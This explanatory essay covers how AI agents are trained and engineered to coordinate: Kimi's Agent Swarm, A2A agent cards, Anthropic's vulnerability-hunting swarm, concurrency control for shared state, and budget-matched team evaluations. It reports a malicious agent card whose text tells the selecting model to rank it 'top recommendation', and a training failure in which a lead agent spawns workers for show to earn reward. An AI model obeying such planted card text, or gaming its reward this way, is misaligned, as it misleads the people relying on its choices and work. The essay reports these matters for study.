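Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain made the case for training in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). They expected longer tasks to make the gains from parallel work too large to ignore. Anthropic had already reported that parallel agents work faster and can use more tokens. They also save memory, because an agent that does five subtasks in sequence is still storing the text of the first four when it reaches the fifth.

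These agents will often have to coordinate. They may edit the same repository or spreadsheet, and they can save each other effort by reporting which approaches have failed. In 2025 engineers arranged most of this coordination by hand, for example by writing roles and effort limits into the instructions for Anthropic's research system.

Ho and Denain doubted that such instructions would last. People once improved GPT-4's answers by adding "let's think step by step" to a request, and later models reasoned that way without being asked because their developers had trained them to. They predicted the same for teamwork, because AI companies will use some of their growing computing power to train models to work together, and because an agent that has seen the task can choose the number of workers better than an engineer who wrote the instructions months earlier.

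In their essay, Ho and Denain conceded that some customers will prefer a cheaper, worse answer, and that the gains are large only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. They believed most economically important tasks split this way, but had no measurements and called the question open. Their forecast covered only the next year or two, and they were much less sure about agents from competing companies.

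The comparison with step-by-step reasoning has a weakness. Training can reinforce the reasoning that leads a single model to a right answer, but when ten agents produce a right answer together, it is hard to tell whose work led to it.

### Kimi Agent Swarm

Five months after the essay, on 27 January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with a partial solution to this problem. In its Agent Swarm feature, a lead agent creates workers as it needs them. Moonshot trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely.

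Moonshot trained only the lead agent. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that a final answer can be right even if some workers did badly, or wrong even if some did well. Moonshot therefore used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as workers, and treated their answers like any other outside information when training the lead agent. Any improvement had to come from how the lead agent split up and assigned the work.

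The score for each attempt had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance term measures the quality of the final result. During training, a lead agent can settle into doing everything itself, in sequence, because it hasn't yet learned to delegate well enough for delegation to help. Moonshot calls this serial collapse, and the parallel term counters it by rewarding the lead agent for starting workers. But that reward can also lead the agent to start many workers without dividing the task meaningfully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term discourages this by rewarding completed subtasks. Moonshot reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the quality of the result was rewarded.

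The finish term can't prevent splitting for show on its own, since a worker with a trivial subtask will complete it too. Moonshot also limited each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of elapsed time rather than total work. For each stage of a task, this measure adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σₜ (lead agent's steps in stage *t* + steps of the slowest worker in stage *t*)

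Suppose the lead agent uses one step to start three workers, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in all. Adding ten workers with trivial five-step jobs leaves the critical-step count at 31. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two workers reduces it to 16.

Moonshot chose training tasks that were hard to finish in sequence within the limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. It never instructed the model to work in parallel. The model's accuracy and its use of parallel workers both rose during training.

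On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, Agent Swarm scored 79.0%, against 72.7% for K2.5 as a single agent, and it reached the same scores three to more than four times as fast. On BrowseComp it scored 78.4%, against 60.6% for the single agent. However, the single agent reached 74.9% on BrowseComp when Moonshot added a method for managing its context window, so most of that gain was available without a team. Moonshot did not compare the swarm with an untrained lead agent that had the same workers, so it is unclear how much training contributed.

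*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as lead agents, gives another reason for caution. Kimi K2.5 averaged among the most workers running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended more on whether the lead agent avoided waiting and repeated work than on the number of workers.

Moonshot has kept expanding the feature. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the April 2026 version could run up to 300 workers and make more than 4,000 tool calls in one task, and the feature now uses a newer model, Kimi K3. A swarm task costs users several times as much as an ordinary agent task.

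Other companies have published less. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 works up to May 2026 and found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trains its coding agents to coordinate. Of those works, 31 had a central or hierarchical controller and only four were swarms. The survey also found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop.

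### Training with nobody in charge

Kimi's results support Ho and Denain's forecast, but Kimi's workers are not equals. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work without a lead. In one task, three agents try to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. One specialises in gathering wood, one in mining and one in crafting. Before each turn, every agent bids a number for the chance to act, and the highest bidder acts.

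The bids also determine how credit is shared. The agent that acts keeps a fraction of the reward equal to one minus its bid, and passes the rest back to the agent that acted before it. Suppose the miner wins a turn with a bid of 0.5 and digs up iron, and the smith then wins with 0.8 and makes a pickaxe worth 10 points. The smith keeps 2 points and passes 8 back. The miner keeps 4 of those, and the other 4 are discarded because nobody acted earlier. An agent that bids high wins more turns but passes back more of the reward, and useful early work gets credit even though it earned no points at the time.

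To train the bidding, Xu and colleagues returned the game to an earlier moment and let the second-highest bidder act instead. They played both versions to the end and trained the original winner towards whichever of its two bids had led to the better result.

On new Minecraft worlds, the team scored 41.5 on average, compared with 20.3 for a single agent trained with the same amount of compute. The team also did better at robot navigation and at research questions, where it answered 21% correctly and the single agent 9%. When the same trained agents took turns in a fixed order instead of bidding, their Minecraft score fell to 23.8. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning who should act. Larger groups lost less performance when some agents were unavailable, which is an advantage of having no lead agent that can fail.

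These were small models, however, and the researchers had assigned their specialities beforehand. The agents also acted one at a time. Xu and colleagues showed that agents can learn to take turns without a manager, but agents that edit the same files at once face a harder problem.

### Four ways to pass information

Outside such experiments, agents coordinate mostly by writing things that other agents read. In the earlier example, one agent changes the invoice function to return cents while another writes a page that expects dollars.

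The first agent could send the other a direct message. This takes little effort if the first agent knows which agent is affected, but often it won't. There are 990 possible pairs among 45 agents, and if every agent told all the others about every change, the messages would soon fill their context windows.

An agent can post information to a forum without knowing who will need it. A post about a change can reach an agent that starts work an hour later. But each agent has to look for the post, and a mistaken post can mislead everyone who reads it.

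A shared task list records each part of the job, its owner and its status. It would show that one agent is writing an invoice page, so that a second doesn't start it too, but it would probably not include the unit of currency. Claiming tasks can also go wrong, as it did when Cursor's equal agents mishandled the lock on their list.

Agents can also communicate through the repository by reading each other's commits. The agent writing the page would see the new function the next time it fetched the main version. This requires no extra messages, but a commit reveals a decision only after an agent has made it, and the agent reading the commit still has to notice that the change matters. Teams can combine these channels. Anthropic, for example, gives its experimental swarms a forum, and a shared repository when they write software.

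### The Agent2Agent protocol

Agents from different companies usually share no forum or repository. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives them a standard way to hand work to each other. Unlike MCP, which connects an agent to tools, A2A connects it to another agent whose model, tools, memory and plans may be hidden from it.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that asks another company's agent for a driving route. The planning agent, called the client, first fetches the other agent's card, a file normally kept at a fixed address on the company's website. The card gives the agent's name, description and version, the web addresses and formats for contacting it, and the types of data it accepts and returns. It also lists the agent's skills, each with a description, keywords and often sample requests. Login requirements and a digital signature are optional parts of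 the card, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

The client then sends a message, such as "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". Every message has an identifier, a label showing whether the client or the other agent sent it, and one or more parts. A part can hold text, a file, a link to a file or structured data such as a table of coordinates. A message can also identify its task, the wider conversation, and other tasks that provide background.

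The other agent can reply at once or create a task. A task moves through the following eight states. A ninth, "unspecified", exists only for technical reasons.

| State | What has happened | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The agent has the task or is doing it | Wait or cancel |
| Input required, authorisation required | The agent has paused because it needs information or permission | Supply it or cancel |
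| Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task has ended | Start a new task |

If the route agent needs a departure time, it moves the task to "input required" and asks. When it finishes, it returns the route as an artifact, the protocol's term for a task's output. A message to a finished task produces an error. The client can follow progress by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open or giving the agent a web address for updates. By default, the client's request waits until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare suspects this is the most common reason long jobs time out.

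A2A has no permanent lead agent, since the same agent can delegate one task and accept another. Within each task, though, one agent makes a request and the other fulfils it, so the relationship is closer to using a tool than to working with a peer. The protocol also doesn't control what agents do to shared state, so two agents that accept tasks through A2A could overwrite each other's changes to the same database.

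### Who governs A2A and who uses it

Google released A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. Since 17 August 2026 the project has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP.

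More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), but an organisation can support a standard without using it much. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) names some actual uses. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let cloud customers run agents that use A2A. Some specialised systems use it too, including one in a telecom operator's 5G network that cut the average times to detect and respond to threats by 40%, according to InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure A2A's contribution.

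Public use is tiny compared with these announcements. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The count leaves out agents on private networks, where companies may do most of their delegation. But it suggests that agents can still find few unfamiliar agents to work with on the open web.

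The cards may also be unreliable. A signature can prove who published a card, but not that the agent can do what the card describes. The researchers judged 27 of the 310 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, included the instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". The model that chooses an agent reads the card's text, so a publisher can use that text to try to influence the choice.

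### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a direct test of equal agents on useful work. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and they all shared a forum. Nobody assigned them parts of the code. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was real and new.

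For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to fixed parts of the same projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 using 27 million. The independent agents used about 310,000 tokens per vulnerability and the swarm about 102,000, so the swarm appears three times as efficient.

Most of this advantage came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core directories, which hold each project's central code, while the swarm could search anywhere. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the core. Counting only its core finds, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per find, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. The estimate still favours the swarm somewhat, even though it includes the tokens spent outside the core.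 But 21 finds are too few for a precise comparison.

The test may therefore show that agents do well when they can choose where to search, and the forum could have helped them choose. The agents also built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. The test doesn't show that a forum makes agents much better at searching a given piece of code. To find out how much the forum contributed, Anthropic would need a third group that could search anywhere but not communicate.

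The swarm found 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, and together they did find 275, more than either found alone. But running the independent agents after the swarm would have added nine vulnerabilities for 6.5 million tokens. The swarm was still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, so with the same tokens it would have found about 64 more, though perhaps in less important code.

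The overlap also suggests that many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. If each method had found a random sample of the same core vulnerabilities, there would be about 230 in total (133 × 21 ÷ 12), and the two methods together found about 142. The true total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the easy ones first.

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics paper, comes closer to the missing comparison. Agents searched for better versions of an exotic quantum material, and a swarm outperformed isolated agents that had the same instructions, quota and tools. The paper attributes this to a broader search, to combining ideas and to agents building on each other's findings. Having more agents may be enough to broaden a search, but agents can't build on findings they never see. For one of the study's two physical models,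 the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.76 with 48, but for the other, 5 agents did as well as 48.

Both searches suit agents working as equals because an agent that finds nothing does not undo what another has found. When Anthropic asked swarms to build a game, whose parts depend on each other, the results were consistently poor.

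## The case for concurrency control beneath the agents

Agents often damage each other's work when they change the same files, servers or records, though they seldom do when they only search for vulnerabilities. Neither a lead agent nor a forum reliably prevents this damage. Some engineers therefore want the software underneath the agents to enforce rules, whatever the agents decide. Databases have worked this way since the 1970s. The database controls how programs' actions overlap, so thousands of programs can change the same bank records at once without having to keep track of each other.

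In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents. They argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication or coordination are old database problems, though how far surveys of agent failures support this is disputed. They limit the claim to agents that can change shared data. Agents with separate inputs are more likely to fail because of bad reasoning or planning.

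The old problems are worse for agents because a model may take seconds or minutes between reading a file and acting on it, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Suppose other agents change a file at random, once every ten minutes on average. If an ordinary program reads the file and writes its result 5 milliseconds later, the chance that the file changed in between is about 1 in 120,000. If an agent takes two minutes, the chance is about 18%.

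Adding agents makes conflicts more likely too. If each pair of agents had an independent 1% chance of a conflict, ten agents would have a 36% chance of at least one, and 45 agents would be almost certain to have one. Yang and colleagues conclude that better models can't make conflicts rare in large groups, though better models might resolve more of them.

### Three terms from databases

A stale read happens when an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one coding agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a feature that uses one of them. While its model is generating output, a second agent tidies up the file and renames the function. The first agent then finishes the feature with a call to a function that no longer exists, even though each agent did its own job correctly.

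The mix-up between cents and dollars is also a stale read, because the new invoice page relied on a version of the function that another worker had since changed. Git didn't detect this because it compares only what each worker changed. Software that also recorded what each worker read could have flagged the page for review, even if no planner had considered currency units. This is a strong argument for the approach, because planners and isolated copies leave this problem unsolved.

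A lost update happens when one agent's change silently erases another's. Suppose two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each writes the whole file back. Only the change written last survives. Separate git branches would prevent this loss, because a merge keeps both changes. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

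A run is serializable if running the agents one after another, in some order, would give the same outcome. Suppose a product costs $100, and one agent takes 10% off while another adds a $5 delivery charge. The price ends at $95 if the discount comes first and $94.50 if the charge comes first. Both outcomes are serializable. If both agents read $100 before either writes, the price ends at $90 or $105, which neither order could produce.

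Serializability allows the agents' tasks to take effect in any order, so someone still has to specify the order if it matters. But it lets a developer check each agent's work on its own instead of checking every way the agents' actions might overlap.

### The canary case

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster of servers managed by Kubernetes. Each service runs as a deployment, and the deployment's image is the packaged version of the program it runs. A faulty update had put three deployments, including the one for a service called geo, on the wrong image.

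Two agents ran at the same time without any coordination. A repair agent had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. A canary agent had to prepare a canary release of geo, a small extra copy that takes a share of the live traffic so that engineers can watch how it behaves. To do this, it was supposed to read geo's current image and create a deployment with the same one.

| Time | Action | Result |
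|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place | Geo has the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists all deployments | It finds three to repair; the canary does not exist yet |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads geo's image | It gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates the canary | The canary has the bad image, and the repair agent's list is out of date |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three deployments | Geo has the right image; the canary keeps the bad one |

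Both agents reported success. If the repair agent had run first, the canary agent would have copied the right image. If the canary agent had run first, the repair agent would have found and fixed all four bad deployments. Either order would have left the canary with the right image, so the actual outcome was not serializable. No alarm went off, because the canary was not yet running and would take traffic only at the next release.

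The repair agent's closing check listed the new canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image, so Lyu and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that neither agent reasoned badly and that a stronger model would have done the same. Still, a closing check can't be a general solution, because the canary agent could just as easily have created the canary a moment after the check.

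Developers often try to prevent conflicts by giving agents separate things to change, as Claude Code's instructions for agent teams do with files. The two agents on the cluster already followed this rule, since the repair agent changed only existing deployments and the canary agent only created a new one. They still conflicted because each changed something the other had read: the repair agent changed an image, and the canary agent added to a list. Bernstein's condition for independent tasks rules out this kind of conflict as well as overlapping writes.

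Isolated copies would not have helped either. A copy made at the start would have contained the bad image, and the two sets of changes would have merged without a conflict. A live cluster also can't really be copied, since only one cluster serves the real traffic.

### Locks and retries

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that either commits, making all its changes permanent, or aborts, leaving none of them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the term to an agent's whole run. The run commits only if it meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise, the software has to reverse or compensate for the run's effects.

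Two-phase locking is a standard way to make transactions serializable. A program takes a shared lock, which other readers can also hold, before it reads an item, and an exclusive lock before it changes one. In the usual version, it keeps all its locks until it commits. If two programs each wait for a lock the other holds, they are deadlocked, and the database aborts one of them and undoes its changes.

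Locking works well when programs hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent that thinks for minutes also holds its locks for minutes. Agents also collect many shared locks, because they search whole repositories and list every service on a cluster before they start. An agent can't change any of those things until every other agent that has read it releases its lock. Software that manages the locks itself can at least prevent the unreleased locks that caused problems in Cursor's early trials.

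The other standard method is optimistic concurrency control, in which programs take no locks. Each program saves its changes in a private buffer. When the program finishes, the database checks whether any data the program read has since changed. If none has, the database applies all the changes together; otherwise it discards them and the program starts again.

A program that runs for a few milliseconds loses little by starting again, but an agent loses minutes or hours of work, and its owner pays for the tokens a second time. Reading widely is a problem here too, because an agent that has listed a whole cluster conflicts with every later change to it, including changes that don't matter for its task. Private buffers don't work when an agent needs to see the effect of one action before it chooses the next. For example, an agent repairing a live service has to restart the real service to find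 out whether the restart helped.

Yang and colleagues want designers to choose between the two methods by how often agents conflict and whether waiting or repeating work wastes more. Agents that edit the same code may need full serializability, for example, while agents in a debate that mostly write their own arguments can manage with less. Designers can also lock single functions instead of whole files, or treat each step as a transaction instead of the whole task. They also want tests that vary the amount of conflict, and training that teaches models to handle it. Yang and colleagues give qualitative arguments for these proposals but don't test them.

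They also suggest telling a rejected agent what the conflict was, instead of just telling it to retry. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM that does this for files. Every file has a version number, and an agent that writes to a file has to give the version it read. If that file or another one the agent relied on has changed, STORM rejects the write. It returns the file's current text, the changes since the agent read it and a list of other files that are now out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. The agent usually has to redo only one edit instead of its whole run.

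*OptiMA* (2025) uses locks instead. Its reasons are that optimistic control aborts many transactions, that some actions can't be undone, and that most of the tools its agents share can't exist in several versions at once.

### How CoAgent works

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent around an agent's ability to judge whether a change matters to its task and redo only the work that depended on the old value, which an ordinary database program can't do. An agent that has read a log can carry on if another agent later adds a line to it. If geo's image changes, the canary agent has to correct one setting but can keep the rest of its work.

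CoAgent is a software layer between the agents and the systems they change, and every tool call passes through it. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in an order. They still run at the same time, but the outcome has to be the same as if they had run one after another in that order. In the canary case, the repair agent came first and the canary agent second.

Every tool declares what it reads and what it changes. Before a tool changes anything, it also has to register an inverse action that can reverse the change. One part of the tool saves whatever the reversal will need, another makes the change, and a third can reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the contents, because nobody could reconstruct them afterwards.

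When an agent reads something, CoAgent tries to return a value that includes the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order and leaves out changes by later ones. It can do this by keeping old versions of files and saving the results of commands. Where neither is possible, it undoes the later agents' changes, lets the read go ahead and notifies those agents, which decide whether to try again.

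Changes take effect immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the second agent adds an item to a list before the first agent does. CoAgent removes the second agent's item, adds the first agent's and puts the second agent's back. If the second agent had instead overwritten the whole list, CoAgent would record the first agent's change without applying it, since the overwrite would have erased it. The software does this without calling the model.

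CoAgent relies on the model when an agent has already read something that an earlier agent then changes. It adds a notification with the new value to the later agent's context, and both agents keep working. At its next step, the notified agent decides whether the change affects its plan, and either ignores it or repairs the affected actions. In the canary case, the canary agent read geo's image again and corrected the canary with a single command, 6.4 seconds after the repair agent changed geo.

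Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Lyu and colleagues explain why with an example in which one agent sets *x* to half of *y* and another sets *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 8, both agents read 8 and write 4. If each agent were then notified of the other's change, they would both write 2, then 1, and never stop. With a fixed order, only the second agent gets a notification. It corrects *y* to 2 and *x* stays at 4, the same result as if the agents had taken turns.

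Some actions, such as making a payment or emailing a customer, cannot be undone. CoAgent does not carry them out until every agent earlier in the order has committed. The run is finished when no agent has changes left to make or notifications left to read.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the outcome is then serializable in the chosen order. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed if it ran alone, that the agents act only through tools that declare their effects correctly, and that a notified agent correctly decides what to repair.

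The assumption about tools is demanding because many agents work through a command line, which can do almost anything without declaring it. CoAgent includes a separate agent that builds suitable tools when other agents ask for them. This agent can only read the system, so it can't cause conflicts. In a test on 71 cluster faults, it built 25 tools, and all 12 that changed something had a working inverse. An agent that used these tools solved 63 of the faults, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line, and took 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools, which served as a checklist of earlier faults. The test shows that declared tools need not make an agent less effective, but it doesn't measure the benefit of concurrency control.

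### Ten workloads

To compare methods, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a live cluster, and wrote a conflicting task for each. Two agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, then worked on each pair ten times with each method. A trial counted as correct if its outcome matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

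| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Substantially more | Far more correct trials than with no coordination; 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | Far more correct trials than with no coordination; 0.95 aborts per trial |
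| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | About 5% fewer correct trials than when the agents took turns |

Both database methods prevented most errors but eliminated nearly all the time that parallel work should save. Running the agents one after the other would have been faster and cheaper than using optimistic control.

The canary case shows how the time was lost. The agents needed 50.2 seconds when they took turns. With locking they needed 53.1 seconds, because they deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the canary agent then had to wait for the repair agent to finish and start over. With optimistic control they needed 63.7 seconds, because the canary agent completed about 32 seconds of work and then had to discard it. CoAgent took 32.8 seconds, just one second more than the uncoordinated run that left the canary on the bad image. (In this comparison, the paper puts the repair of geo at 15.7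 seconds rather than 8.2, but the agents acted in the same order.)

Every pair of tasks was designed to produce a conflict, so these results show how each method handles conflicts but not how often they happen in practice. If agents rarely conflict, optimistic control rarely has to discard anything. The test also had only two agents, and a run with twenty could produce long chains of notifications and repairs.

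Khan's measurements are much more favorable to the old methods. In sessions designed to cause many conflicts, the extra token cost of optimistic control rose in proportion to the share of attempts it aborted. It was close to zero with no aborts and about 54% when half the attempts were aborted. Locking cost no more than an unprotected run in two of three other workloads. In the third, where three agents handled a support ticket, it cost about 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

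The two sets of results probably differ because the transactions differed in size. In Khan's tests, a transaction was one read, one response from the model and one write, so an abort wasted a single response. In CoAgent's tests, a transaction was the agent's entire run. Small transactions therefore make the old methods practical, but they protect less. An agent may read geo's image in one step and use it ten steps later, after the transaction that covered the read has ended.

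### S-Bus, SagaLLM and CodeCRDT

S-Bus (Khan, 2026) is designed to protect such earlier reads without asking agents to declare them. It stores shared data on a server and records which version of each item an agent has requested. In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read a shared description of the database, which names PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the database in the description to SQLite. When one of the two readers submits its work, S-Bus rejects the submission because the description has changed. The agent reads the new description and tries again.

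Khan tested S-Bus and two established databases with up to 64 agents writing at once. The three systems rejected 427,308 conflicting changes, and no change corrupted the data. But in Khan's main workload, the record of requests covered only 26.1% of the references agents made to shared data within a single step. The rest came from text already in the agents' conversation histories. Keeping the record for a whole session raised coverage, though Khan estimates it stayed below 70%. S-Bus therefore reliably detects the conflicts it can observe but misses many others.

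S-Bus also assumes that each agent has its own item to write. In a test where several agents wrote one shared text, S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones, and every result contradicted itself. When later writes replaced earlier ones instead, 85.6% of results contradicted themselves.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) deals mainly with failures partway through a task. It uses the saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987 for transactions too long to hold locks. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that commit separately, and pairs each with a compensation, an action that reverses its effect. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to get a train ticket, SagaLLM cancels the hotel and then the flight.

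Compensation rarely restores the exact previous state. The airline may charge a fee, and somebody else may have taken the hotel room by the time the agent wants it again. Sagas also relax isolation, so another agent can see the hotel booking and arrange a taxi before SagaLLM cancels the booking. Some actions have no compensation. *Atomix* (2026) points out that compensation can't prevent an irreversible email from going out. Atomix therefore controls when such an action may take effect, much as CoAgent does.

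Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family is coordinating arrivals and cooking for Thanksgiving dinner when a flight is delayed. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by storing the constraints and completed actions outside the model and having separate agents check the plan. In another problem, traffic near an airport slows before a wedding. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled this correctly, although the plan from OpenAI's o1 also got everyone there on time. They report individual examples but no success rates. The tests support keeping a record outside the model, but they don't show that sagas prevent conflicts, because the agents never changed the same data at once.

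*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) lets agents edit one document at the same time without locks. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure that merges simultaneous edits by fixed rules so that every copy ends up the same. One agent writes an outline with unfinished items, and others claim them. To claim an item, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents wrote at the same moment, the rules keep only one name, and the other agent chooses another item. If an agent crashes, the harness can free its claim after two minutes.

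Pugachev ran six small web programming tasks 600 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, half with parallel agents and half in sequence. Parallel work was 13.1% slower on average, ranging from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower depending on the task. In the three tasks that slowed down, the parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code, which probably explains much of the delay. Pugachev did not compare the method with locks.

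Every copy of the document matched in every run. But from a check of 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5% to 10% of runs had conflicts in meaning, such as two agents declaring the same thing. Yang and colleagues object to relying on CRDTs because the program may not work even though CRDTs guarantee that all agents end up with the same document.

### When the model misjudges a conflict

The main objection to CoAgent is that its guarantee depends on the model. A traditional database guarantees serializability without relying on its programs to judge conflicts. In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered, and the outcome was wrong. If each conflict carried an independent 5% risk, a project with 20 conflicts would have a 64% chance of at least one such error. Yang and colleagues also object that nobody can debug or audit coordination that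 happens inside a model. CoAgent can record that it sent a notification, but not why the agent ignored it.

Lyu and colleagues reply that they used a cheap model and expect a stronger or specially trained one to make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their comparison with the alternatives is a better argument. Without coordination, 87% of the trials went wrong, and the database methods lost most of the benefit of running agents in parallel. CoAgent also leaves the model only one decision, since software handles the order, the reversals and the delay before irreversible actions.

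The reply is convincing for work that people can check and correct later, but less so for a payment. CoAgent holds the payment until all earlier agents have committed. The paying agent therefore gets every relevant notification first, but it can still misjudge one.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose a stricter check for such cases. In their example, an agent orders supplies after reading the stock level, the supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. The certifier withdraws the certificate after the agent reads it but before the agent places the order. The company's database has no record of the withdrawal, so it can accept the order as a serializable transaction even though the reason for the order no longer holds.

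He and Yu's software records everything the agent was shown. In its strict mode, an order goes through only if none of those inputs has changed, and the software keeps them valid until the order is final. A more lenient mode accepts some changes if the order is still justified under a rule written beforehand. Neither mode uses the model's judgment to decide whether an order goes through. The prototype prevented every error that He and Yu introduced in their tests and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per transaction.

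That figure doesn't include the time an agent needs to redo its reasoning after a rejection. In strict mode, an agent that reads widely will often lose work to changes that don't matter, which CoAgent avoids by using the model. A sensible compromise, though neither paper tests it, may be to trust the model with reversible changes and use the strict check for irreversible ones. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, so many teams could probably tolerate the extra rejections.

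## Do more agents give better results for the same cost?

A team of agents may not be worth its cost, even if rules keep the agents from damaging each other's work. Anthropic's research system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. A company could instead spend those tokens on a single agent, by letting it think longer or by running it several times and taking the most common answer. A fair test therefore compares a team with a single agent that has the same model, tools and budget.

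### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If five agents answer a question and then each revises its answer after reading the others', they call the model ten times. Many studies compared such a team with a single call. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how misleading this comparison can be, using published results for 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five debating agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers without debate 74.7%. The debate was about 3 points less accurate than the vote, even though it used more computing.

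*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) cites the well-known 2024 paper *More Agents Is All You Need* as an example of the belief that adding agents improves results. The 2024 paper's method was to ask a model the same question many times and take a vote. The agents never communicated, so the results support repeated attempts but don't test teamwork.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies, in which teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, the team lost its lead when compared with a vote over several answers, though most of these 53 leads were small enough to be due to chance. In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than single agents given repeated attempts or a matched budget. But sceptics wrote six of the nine studies, so we can't use the audit to estimate how often teams fail in general.

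No study can hold everything equal. The audit tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of attempts and tool calls. Two systems that use the same number of tokens may take very different amounts of time, because agents working in parallel finish sooner. But exact equality isn't always necessary. To show that a team is better, a study has to give the single agent at least as much of the resource as the team. It can show that the team isn't better even if the single agent gets less, as the vote did in the debate example.

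Some researchers prefer to let each system use as many resources as it normally would, then report how much it used. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) takes this approach, which helps buyers judge whether a product is worth its price. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) similarly compares six team setups with a single agent, using the same tools and scoring for all of them, and reports both accuracy and token use. A matched budget is better for finding out whether teamwork itself improved the results.

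### Google's 180 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to make such a comparison on tasks that require many steps and tool calls. Their 180 configurations combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with four benchmarks and five designs:

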